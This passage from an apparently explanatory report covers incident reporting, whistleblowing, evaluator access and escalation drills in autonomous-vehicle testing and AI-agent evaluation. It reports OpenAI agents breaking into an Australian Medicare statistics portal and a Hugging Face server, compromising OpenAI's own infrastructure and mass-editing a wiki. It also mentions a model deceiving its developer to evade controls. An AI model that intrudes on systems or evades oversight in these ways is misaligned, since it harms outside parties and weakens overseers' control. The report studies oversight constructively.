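| Federal order, serious crashes | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days after the company has notice | Yes, on public roads |
| Federal order, lesser crashes | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or any damage if the automated car was alone or hit something | 15th of the following month | Yes, on public roads |
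| California test permit | A collision causing damage, injury or death | 10 days, under the rules before the 2026 rewrite | Yes |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Yes, including unreleased models |
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Unclear before release |

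The federal order covers prototypes, with or without a safety operator on board, if the driving system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. A company has notice as soon as it receives information about a crash from any source and in any form, including speech, even if it has not checked the facts. If a safety operator mentions to a supervisor in the hallway that the car knocked a cyclist over, the five-day reporting period begins. A company that keeps no record of such remarks can miss the deadline without realising it. The penalty can reach $27,874 a day, or about $836,000 for a report 30 days late.

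NHTSA's crash reporting order does not require companies to report near misses, such as when a test car brakes late behind a cyclist and the operator takes over in time. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies, which it estimates already spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports. Manufacturers must separately report safety defects, but someone inside the company first has to conclude that a fault is a defect. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 version of the order for doing little about companies that under-report.

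Regulators learn about many weaknesses in a test programme only after a crash. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, no federal rule requires companies to manage safety risks when they test automated vehicles on public roads. Some companies voluntarily send NHTSA a safety self-assessment, but the agency does not evaluate it.

California's reporting rules have been stricter for tests than for commercial service. The San Francisco transport authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (SFCTA, 2025) explains that companies with test permits had to report collisions, takeovers and mileage to the DMV, but companies with deployment permits did not. Reported test mileage fell from 9.1 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because the robotaxi company Waymo moved more of its cars from testing to deployment, so part of the drop was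 in reporting rather than driving. The DMV narrowed the takeover reports in 2026.

SB 53 covers incidents during testing, but its threshold for a critical safety incident is high. Tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), stealing them, or losing control of the model qualifies only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only other qualifying incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server and reads some files would usually not meet any of these criteria.

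The EU AI Act exempts research and testing that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service, so it is uncertain how far the Act's duty to report incidents covers a developer's own evaluations. The United States has no general federal reporting duty. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, wants to require companies to report containment failures. In a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, he said he could not be sure the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented, because companies still report such incidents voluntarily.

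### What Cruise told regulators

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The car had no safety operator on board, so Cruise had to find out what had happened from recordings and from staff who went to the scene.

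Cruise (2024) made public an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. The firm was working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and did not interview the regulators. Its account of the meetings with officials therefore rests mainly on Cruise employees' memories and messages.

Inside the company, news of the dragging went from an informal chat message to senior leaders in less than three hours. At 3:45 a.m., the director of systems integrity posted in a chat channel with 77 members that the car had moved after the impact, and confirmed to a colleague that he believed the pedestrian was underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed, and at 6:25 the chief operating officer wrote to six other senior leaders about it.

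It could have happened sooner. A contractor at the scene had seen a trail of blood on the road, and the company's incident database held photographs from the scene by 2:23 a.m. A 45-second video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but staff were not notified until 6:28 a.m., when the software had finished processing the rest of the car's data.

At 6:45, senior leaders discussed correcting the company's public statement and decided against it. They were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed Cruise for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, well after senior members of their team knew otherwise.

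Before Cruise's staff briefed officials, NHTSA asked by email how the car had moved after the impact and whether its system could tell that a pedestrian was underneath. While preparing for the briefing, a deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case officials asked about it, but planned to play the video and wait for questions.

The video showed nine camera views at once, and the dragging appeared in one of them. Even with a good connection, a viewer watching the Nissan hit someone could easily have missed it. In three of the briefings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video fully and clearly, and Cruise's staff did not tell them what they had missed. The executive who briefed the mayor's office told the lawyers that she had not known about the dragging beforehand. The director who had posted the 3:45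 message was in the same meeting and did not mention the dragging.

Cruise did send NHTSA a copy of the video within hours, and employees said they discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport agencies. The lawyers found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators, but they concluded that Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" showed a basic misunderstanding of what regulators need to know (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

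The California DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false written report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

The missing sentence mattered because Cruise was deciding alone whether its cars were safe to drive. Early on the afternoon of 3 October, safety and engineering staff asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding it. If officials had known about the dragging that morning, they could have considered the same question without Cruise's interest in the answer.

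An organisation can prevent this kind of failure by writing down the worst facts it knows before a briefing and naming the person who will read them out. A sentence such as "After hitting her, our car dragged her about 20 feet" takes a few seconds to say and doesn't depend on a video link. Someone should also check afterwards that the officials understood. The lawyers found no sign that anyone at Cruise's meeting that evening asked whether regulators knew about the dragging.

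### The Medicare portal and the German wiki

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the portal held combined figures on healthcare use, but no patients' medical histories or bank details. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

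Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach from emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and the prime minister's office found out nine days after the email was sent. Australia announced the breach on 24 September.

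| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 |
| Internal record to email | 29 |
| Email to public announcement | 14 |

OpenAI attributed the 29 days between 12 August and its email to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking was sensible, but the company could have sent a provisional warning first. NHTSA's order takes this approach to crashes, requiring a company to report what it knows within five days and correct it later. A five-day limit from 12 August would have brought the email forward by 24 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach and Services Australia had not detected it either.

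The email's destination also added to the delay. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lists security email addresses among its preferred ways to report flaws in other organisations' software. Email suits a researcher who finds a flaw that perhaps nobody has exploited. But OpenAI's own agent had already used this flaw to enter a government server, and somebody at the company should have kept phoning the agency until a person answered. OpenAI had acted much faster over Hugging Face, which it contacted immediately and named publicly the next day, although Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then.

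A second case, which became public in September, involved no obvious break-in. OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding site, starting in mid-May. Outside researchers documented the edits, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to behaviour it had already described. It added that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits).

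The explanation is partly right. As The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, the EU code that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents does not clearly fit either category. SB 53 would not clearly have required a report either, because nobody was hurt. But OpenAI did not need a standard to tell the wiki's owner. It had also already published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on reporting critical safety incidents externally, so it had at least considered when to tell outsiders about the most serious cases.

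On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports of earlier incidents. Any employee can now flag a possible case of misalignment, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

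Cases in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party are on the track that has no timetable. Someone whose server an agent has entered could therefore wait longer for a warning than the public waits to read about a model that invented a citation. OpenAI could fix this by setting a short deadline for warning the people affected and a longer one for publishing a full account. The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI's own staff decide what counts. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and is working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government.

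A company that reports its own incidents invites criticism that a silent competitor avoids. When the UK AI Security Institute published an account of its own July incident, it gave critics most of the facts they used against it. Mandatory reporting would reduce this disadvantage, because every developer would have to publish.

### Legal protection for employees who report

When an organisation does not report a problem, someone who works there may decide to report it. Anyone, including a safety operator, can use the online form or NHTSA hotline listed on California DMV's *Report an Autonomous Vehicle Incident or Safety Concern*. Reporting is easy, but whether the law protects the person afterwards depends on who they work for, what they report and whom they tell.

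Federal law prohibits vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers from punishing employees for reporting a safety defect or a breach of the reporting rules. A separate law lets NHTSA pay employees and contractors 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Contractors can therefore qualify for a reward but, unlike employees, are not explicitly protected from losing work for reporting. California protects employees in any industry who tell the government or their own managers about something they reasonably believe breaks the law.

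SB 53 has its own narrow protection for staff at AI developers. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. The report must concern a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

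The law does not cover engineers outside the safety team or contractors who run evaluations. Nor does it protect reports to the press or to outside evaluators such as METR. A danger can also be serious without breaking any law or threatening 50 lives. The OpenAI employees who emailed executives about unmonitored tests, months before the Hugging Face intrusion, might have struggled to show that their concern met the law's test. In an open letter in June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies had argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while governments have yet to regulate many of the risks.

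European law is broader in one respect. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, protects contractors and the staff of subcontractors as well as employees. It also protects someone who goes to the press if they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if the public faces imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of the law.

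A test organisation can use contracts to fill much of the gap in legal protection. It can promise contractors the same protection as employees, require staffing agencies to honour that promise, and name an outside recipient for serious concerns that don't involve a breach of the law. Without such a clause, a contractor deciding whether to phone a regulator has to guess whether they will lose work for it.

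### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the autumn of 2026. All three dispute the company's reasons, and two of them said it had objected to their contact with outside safety organisations.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for "the way I communicated with METR", although talking to METR was his job. He added that the company did not specify which messages it meant and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

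Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied having shared any. In their joint letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers maintain that they coordinated with board members and senior executives about their outside contacts. They also acknowledge that Wang once opened a sensitive email by accident, but say she told an executive about it.

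OpenAI maintains that it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company described a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter covers. It said it forgives honest mistakes and encourages critical debate about safety. It did not disclose what the information was, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

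The public evidence cannot settle the dispute. An employer may have good reasons for not publishing details of an employee's misconduct, and an employee may not know everything the employer found. Mowshowitz, who sides with the researchers, argues that OpenAI's past treatment of critics justifies scepticism. That history is a reason to ask for evidence about this case, but it does not show who is right. The relevant evidence probably exists, and an independent reviewer could compare Korbak's messages to METR with OpenAI's policy and the terms OpenAI had agreed with METR, without publishing any of them.

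Colleagues have to decide what they can safely say before anyone resolves the case. If they believe the researchers, they could lose their jobs for contact with an evaluator. OpenAI's account implies a limit they must not exceed, but the public statements do not specify it. Under either account, it is safer to tell outsiders less. The letter asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, which would help whichever account is true.

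### Confidentiality and outside evaluators

A company has good reasons to restrict what evaluators see. Records of an agent's attack can contain passwords, customer data and instructions for exploiting unrepaired flaws. They can also reveal how the company trains its models, which competitors would like to know. If every employee could decide alone what to send out, a well-meant email could cause a second security incident.

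But the company's control over access also affects what evaluators can find. METR's researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI first invited them for two days and then invited them back twice. They often worked until 10 at night, but did not learn how the agents had organised themselves until their last day there. If OpenAI had not invited them back, their report would have missed one of its most important findings.

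Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, pointed out that the review covered only a small part of the incident. He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company had fixed it. OpenAI's technical report covered the wider period, but in less depth. OpenAI described the collaboration as an important precedent and said it would use what it had learned to better support later investigations.

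Evaluators who work by invitation also need the company to invite them back. The METR team said in a footnote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. An evaluator therefore has something to lose by publishing a harsh report, much like a safety officer who works for the test lead. This doesn't show that the METR team softened its findings, and its report was more detailed than OpenAI's own.

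Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though their makers also care about intellectual property. Companies in those industries usually have to let safety regulators in, but AI developers can mostly choose whether to do so, and can withdraw an invitation when the questions become uncomfortable.

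OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give third-party evaluators more access. Four weeks later, the company said it was still finalising the contracts. Their terms will matter more than the number of evaluators. A contract could let evaluators choose which weeks and systems to examine, guarantee them enough time, and allow the company to remove text from their report only for reasons the contract lists, such as that the text describes an unrepaired flaw. If the two sides disagreed about a deletion, someone acceptable to both could decide.

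The contract should also cover conversations with staff. It could name the kinds of information that employees may share freely, those that need approval, and a person who must answer requests within a day. Employees could then raise a concern with an evaluator without asking the manager responsible for the test. A researcher in Korbak's position would have a written rule to follow, and a company that accused a researcher of breaking it would have to say which part.

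## Training and drills

Rules about whom to warn, and when, do little for people who have never practised following them. An operator who has read the stop procedure once may hesitate when they need to use it at 45 mph, and a test lead who has promised to welcome concerns may still snap at someone who raises one.

Safety operators need to know how the system fails, not just how it works, and to practise taking over until they can do it without looking for the controls. Everyone on a trial needs practice in saying clearly that something is wrong. Test leads need to practise repeating the warning back, asking what the speaker wants done, and giving a decision. On-call staff need to practise triage with incomplete information. The OpenAI responders who let a run continue on 27 June 2026 had worked out what the agents were doing. They might have benefited more from practice in recognising a decision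 that other people needed to know about.

### What Uber taught before and after the crash

Uber had trained its operators for a situation much like the one in Tempe. According to the NTSB, trainees spent at least three weeks in the classroom, on a closed course and on the road. On the closed course they faced motorised dummies simulating pedestrians, including jaywalkers. They also practised keeping their hands and feet ready to take over, as Uber required. They had to pass a written test and a driving test, then spend a week with a mentor who could approve them or ask for more training.

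The operator in Tempe completed this course in July 2017 and later attended refresher classes. Her instructors covered the phone rule in the first week. When NTSB investigators visited the site after the crash, they saw posters beside the drivers' lounge about not using a phone in the driver's seat.

Uber rewrote the course before it resumed testing in December 2018:

| | Before the crash | After the restart |
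|---|---|---|
| Length | At least three weeks | At least three weeks, with 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before operating a test vehicle |
| Driving | Jaywalkers, cyclists, animals and aggressive drivers | Emergency manoeuvres, defensive driving, reversing and parking |
| Technology | Limits of Uber's system | Limits of Uber's system and of Volvo's own safety systems |
| Crew communication | No separate module | Taught to both members of the crew |
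| Fatigue and distraction | Phone rule, but no fatigue policy | Modules on both |
| Later checks | Some refresher classes | Annual recertification, and remedial training |
| Phone and disciplinary rules | Part of a larger booklet | Separate documents that each operator signs |

Operators who stayed on from the old job needed at least 30 more hours of training, mainly in driving skills and communication.

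Most of the additions are sensible, but it is hard to see how any of them would have kept the Tempe operator from starting a television show, since she already knew the rule against it. During the old course, she showed that she could watch for pedestrians with an instructor or mentor nearby, but that did not establish whether she would still do so eight months later, alone at night, when supervisors rarely looked at the video.

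Operators therefore need supervision as well as training. Supervisors who review recordings can see which habits fade after the course, and trainers can work on those. If nobody reviews the recordings, operators soon learn that the company does not check whether their hands are near the wheel. Uber's new course may well be better than the old one, but the company introduced it along with second operators, gaze cameras and a 25 mph limit, so nobody can separate its effect from theirs.

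### Two days of training for experienced drivers

Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, interviewed the trainer and all six safety operators of a self-driving minibus in Oxfordshire. The operators were bus drivers with 4 to 16 years of experience, and their training took less than two days.

The drivers tried the bus on a disused runway before their classroom session, because the trainers thought the explanations would mean more to people who had already felt the bus drive itself. A four-hour session on the real route followed, or 40 minutes each if divided equally among six drivers. The drivers took no formal test, but each had to complete at least two loops in the driver's seat, and the trainer would have removed anyone who gave cause for concern.

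The drivers liked the training, and the bus ran for 12 weeks without a safety incident or near miss. The trainer told them to take control whenever they were in doubt, but he also encouraged them to relax and override the system less often. They intervened less for safety reasons as their trust grew, though they also thought the technology had improved.

One driver said that when the bus mounted a kerb at a roundabout, he did not take over immediately because "it can go quite close to the kerb, but it usually corrects itself". He had learned this on the job, after his training ended. A trainer riding along a month later could have heard about the incident and settled with all six drivers how close the bus could get to a kerb before they should take over.

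Flower and colleagues recommend keeping automation experts on board for a while after formal training, because the drivers they interviewed had different ideas of what the system could do. The researchers relied on the interviews and did not measure how quickly the drivers took over from the system. None of the drivers reported trouble concentrating, but people judge their own attention poorly.

### What the guidance covers

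The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends making training harder in stages. Trainees start with ordinary driving and then watch the automated system handle scripted situations with known outcomes. Next, instructors create situations that the system cannot handle, or run it with a part degraded, so that trainees learn to recognise the signs and take over. Random exercises teach them to notice when their own attention has slipped. Refresher courses should repeat skills that operators rarely use on the road, such as evasive manoeuvres, and operators may need retraining after a long break from testing.

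SAE International (2020) added this material to its own guidance, J3018, and upgraded the document from an information report to a recommended practice. BSI covers similar topics in PAS 1884, the British guide for safety operators. Its training topics include unexpected vehicle behaviour, handover points and the criteria for aborting a test. The guide also covers skills tests, refresher training and training records. In its code of practice, the Department for Transport expects organisers to ensure that operators are competent and understand the limits of the technology.

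These documents contain much less about how concerns are passed on and handled outside the vehicle. The consortium wants crews to practise communicating with control facilities, share their experiences with engineers after each trip, and know the procedures for contacting colleagues after an incident, by which it means an event such as a crash. It does not ask companies to rehearse what happens when an operator reports a worrying pattern and the supervisor is busy. BSI's list of topics includes safety protocols but does not name escalation.

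Newer guidance extends to people outside the car. A practice that the consortium published in August covers the training and assessment of remote assistants (AVSC, 2026). Uber's *2025 Safety Guidelines for Autonomous Mobility and Delivery Providers* list examples of what its partner companies might have in place, including round-the-clock on-call support, a process for triage and for restricting the fleet after an incident, and periodic tabletop exercises in which staff talk through how to retrieve a vehicle after a collision (Uber, 2025). Uber does not verify the evidence behind its partners' safety plans.

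In December 2021, the AVSC announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited how Argo AI, a developer of self-driving cars, selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. SAE is also working on a skill certification for test drivers. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure and keeps records of it, but needs a drill to find out whether a concern raised late at night reaches anyone.

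### How to challenge the person in charge

Airlines developed most of the methods for speaking up. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), an NTSB study of 37 accidents, found that in 31 of them, someone in the cockpit had failed to monitor or challenge another person's error. Often a junior pilot had seen the problem but only hinted at it.

Graded assertiveness gives people a series of steps for raising a concern, each more direct than the last. In one version, by the airline captain and psychologist Robert Besco, the steps are probe, alert, challenge and emergency. Suppose a crewless survey boat is on a trial run across a harbour. An assistant in the control room on shore notices that the boat's position on the chart has not changed for a minute, although the video shows the boat moving. Sam, the test lead, wants to finish the last leg.

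| Step | What the assistant says or does |
|---|---|
| Probe: ask about what looks wrong | "Has the boat's position frozen on the chart?" |
| Alert: name the danger | "It hasn't updated for a minute. The boat may not know how close it is to the ferry lane." |
| Challenge: say what should happen | "Sam, stop the boat until we have a position." |
| Emergency: act | Calls "stop, stop, stop" and presses the stop button |

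The assistant can go through all four steps in 20 seconds. The opening question does almost no harm if the assistant is wrong, and Sam may solve the problem at once. If a ferry is already in view, the assistant should skip to the last step.

The two-challenge rule limits how many times someone repeats a concern before acting. In an airliner, a pilot who gets no adequate response to two challenges assumes that the other pilot is incapacitated and takes control. In the harbour, an assistant with stop authority would press the button after two such challenges, and one without it would call the duty safety officer. A team should agree beforehand what counts as an adequate response. An adequate response answers the concern, for example "The backup receiver shows us 300 metres from the lane" rather than "Let's just finish this leg."

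With closed-loop communication, the speaker also finds out whether the message got through. The assistant addresses Sam by name, Sam repeats "stopping the boat until we have a position", and the assistant confirms this and watches the speed fall to zero. *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues, 2018) analysed 387 spoken orders during the emergency treatment of 89 injured children. Staff closed the loop on about a quarter of the orders and completed those 3.6 times sooner than the rest. The study was observational, so part of the difference may be that staff were more likely to repeat orders they could carry out immediately.

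### Whether speaking-up training works

Airlines teach these methods as part of crew resource management, training that began around 1980 and teaches crews to use what everyone on board knows. Researchers have evaluated it and similar hospital courses many times. The results get weaker and less certain as the measure moves from what people think to whether anyone gets hurt.

*Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations. Participants liked the training, and it had large effects on their attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on their knowledge. *Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?* (Salas, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 28 published accounts from aviation, medicine and other industries. It found positive reactions but mixed results for learning and behaviour, and could not determine whether the training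 made organisations safer. A tester can sincerely agree that juniors should challenge seniors and still not speak up during a test.

*Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (Pian-Smith, Simon and colleagues, 2009) studied 40 trainee anaesthetists who were taught the rule between two simulated operations. In the second operation, they challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively, but their challenges to nurses did not improve. The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from having already done one simulation.

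*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of a 50-minute workshop on speaking up, with 71 practising anaesthetists. In a simulated operation, those who had attended the workshop did not speak up significantly more than those who had not. With about 35 people in each group, a trial like this would more often than not miss a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of people who speak up. The result still suggests that an hour's workshop will not greatly change how readily experienced staff speak up.

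The senior person's behavior may matter more. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them during a simulated operation. The surgeon then made a deliberate error. Of the 28 encouraged students, 23 spoke up, compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged students. The participants were students rather than test engineers, and the encouragement had come only minutes earlier, but a difference of 52 percentage points is still a good reason to train test leads at least as carefully as the people who report to them.

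*Saving Lives* (Hughes, Gregory and colleagues, 2016) combined 129 studies of team training in healthcare. Trained staff did better on the job by 0.67 standard deviations, so a typical trained person would outperform about 75 of 100 untrained ones. The effect on results such as patient harm was smaller, at 0.37 standard deviations. The studies measured teamwork as a whole, which includes more than speaking up, and many had no randomised comparison group.

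A large randomised trial of teamwork training in childbirth found no reduction in harm. In *Effects of Teamwork Training on Adverse Outcomes and Process of Care in Labor and Delivery* (2007), Nielsen, Goldman and colleagues assigned seven hospitals to a course based on crew resource management and eight to carry on as before. The trial covered 28,536 deliveries. After the training, 8.3 per cent of deliveries in the trained hospitals involved a serious problem, compared with 7.2 per cent in the others. With only 15 hospitals, the trial could not rule out either a worthwhile benefit or a real harm. Trained teams did begin emergency caesareans faster, in 21 minutes rather than 33.

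Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) reported a better result in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*. They compared 74 American veterans' hospitals that had received training with 34 that had not yet received it. Deaths after surgery fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the others. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, so staff at the trained ones may have been keener to improve. The programme also included much more than a course. Teams prepared for two months, introduced briefings and checklists, and answered questions about their progress every three months for a year.

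No trial has tested speaking-up training on crews of autonomous vehicles or on staff who evaluate AI agents. Accidents are too rare for a single company to see the effect of training in its own accident record. A company should expect a course to improve how people talk about safety, but it should check for itself a few months later whether they also act differently.

### Practising with injected faults

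An operator may drive for months without seeing a dangerous fault, so trainers have to create some. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium suggests using simulators for faults that could cause injury and warns companies never to run fault-injection evaluations on public roads.

*HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find weaknesses in a drone system by starting with safe, cheap tests and moving on to real ones. The method was not designed to train pilots, but a trainer could use the same progression. It grew out of an incident in 2023, when one of the team's autonomous drones crossed the boundary of its permitted area and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. Before take-off, the pilot had not set the drone to respond to crossing the boundary, and had left the throttle slightly too high. The pilot also lost track of where the drone was going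 and reacted late.

The researchers began with software that simulated a pilot. It made mistakes such as changing flight mode at a bad moment, while a simulator showed what the drone would do. The team ran 700 of about 160,000 possible combinations of actions, settings and wind. These runs produced many abnormal flights at no risk, but the researchers could only imagine how a real pilot would have seen and handled them.

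They then sorted the results into nine groups, chose 29 tests, and ran them with a person using a real controller to fly a simulated drone. Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 outcomes problematic. In three tests the pilot pressed the switch that kills the motors. One drone landed at once, another flew back to its launch point, and the third resisted the pilot's attempts to control it and crashed. A pilot who had practised only the first case would have believed that the switch always worked.

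This level also helped explain the throttle mistake. The drone would not start its motors unless the throttle was fully down, but the pilot needed it in the middle in case they had to take control suddenly. Pilots had to move it during take-off, while watching several drones. They nearly always remembered, but often put it slightly in the wrong place. The researchers concluded that a reminder would not be enough, so they changed the take-off routine to let the throttle stay in the middle and added a warning for when it was not. If well-trained people keep making the same mistake, it is usually better to redesign the task than to train them again.

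The team had completed only one field test, which confirmed that a fix worked. Real flights can reveal faults that simulators miss. The researchers' own system once had a fault that occurred in about one in seven real take-offs but never in simulation. A single field test would miss such a fault 86 per cent of the time, and it would take 20 take-offs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − (6/7)²⁰ ≈ 0.95).

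Chambers and colleagues used an app that told the pilot what to do and when. This works for testing the drone, but a pilot being tested has to notice the fault unprompted, so trainers should keep the faults without the prompts. Some sessions should also contain no fault, or trainees will learn to expect one and take over at the first odd noise.

### Testing whether a concern gets through

Fault injection usually ends when the operator takes over, but an escalation drill continues until somebody has changed the test and recorded why. A drill can start with either a planted fault or a planted concern. A planted fault, such as a sensor that drops out on a closed course, tests whether anyone notices and speaks up. With a planted concern, an operator who knows about the drill reports a realistic but invented problem. This can be done during ordinary road testing because nothing is wrong with the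 car, but it doesn't test whether people notice problems.

A controller from the safety department runs the drill and notes the time of each step. Staff should know that drills happen but not when. Everyone treats a report as real until the controller ends the drill, which happens immediately if a real problem arises. If a test lead orders the cars off a street, the controller can cancel the order once it reaches the first crew. This confirms that the order gets through but avoids losing the whole shift. A drill should never count against anyone's performance record, because people who expect punishment will report everything at first and later resent reporting.

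Suppose that a company runs 40 drills with planted faults in a year:

| Step | Drills in which it happened | Share of drills that got this far | Median minutes since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the fault | 36 | 90% | 5 |
| Judges it worth reporting | 32 | 89% | 2 |
| Tells somebody | 30 | 94% | 4 |
| Message reaches a person with authority | 27 | 90% | 11 |
| That person decides | 21 | 78% | 48 |
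| Staff carry out the decision | 20 | 95% | 9 |
| Someone records it | 18 | 90% | 20 |

In this invented example, every step looks tolerable on its own, but only half of the faults led to action. The decision is the slowest step and seems the least reliable, so a deputy for the person who decides might help more than another course on speaking up. But 27 is a small sample, so the true share behind the 21 out of 27 could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 89 per cent, which overlaps with the range for noticing. The long delay is stronger evidence that the decision is the problem.

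### How many drills are enough

A company that has run 30 drills without a failure may feel that its route for concerns is reliable. To see how much it has shown, let *p* be the true chance that a drill fails. The chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest failure rate that the company cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

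(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

A route that loses almost one concern in ten could therefore still have a perfect record. Dividing three by the number of drills is a quick way to get nearly the same answer.

| Drills | Failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

A company would need 29 drills without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its route meets the process engineers' standard of working nine times in ten. This is a strict test, because a route that works 95 per cent of the time has only a 23 per cent chance of passing 29 drills in a row (0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.23). The company could instead plan 46 drills and allow one failure, which is equally strong evidence. It has to choose the number of drills in advance, because the calculation no longer holds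 if it keeps adding drills until the result looks good.

The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent. Ten drills with each of three crews reveal less than one drill with each of thirty crews, because a careful crew will succeed every time. If results within a crew have a correlation of 0.2, the 30 drills provide only as much information as about 11 independent ones, and a perfect record is still consistent with a failure rate of about 24 per cent. A company should spread its drills across crews, shifts and supervisors, and hold many of them at night and at weekends.

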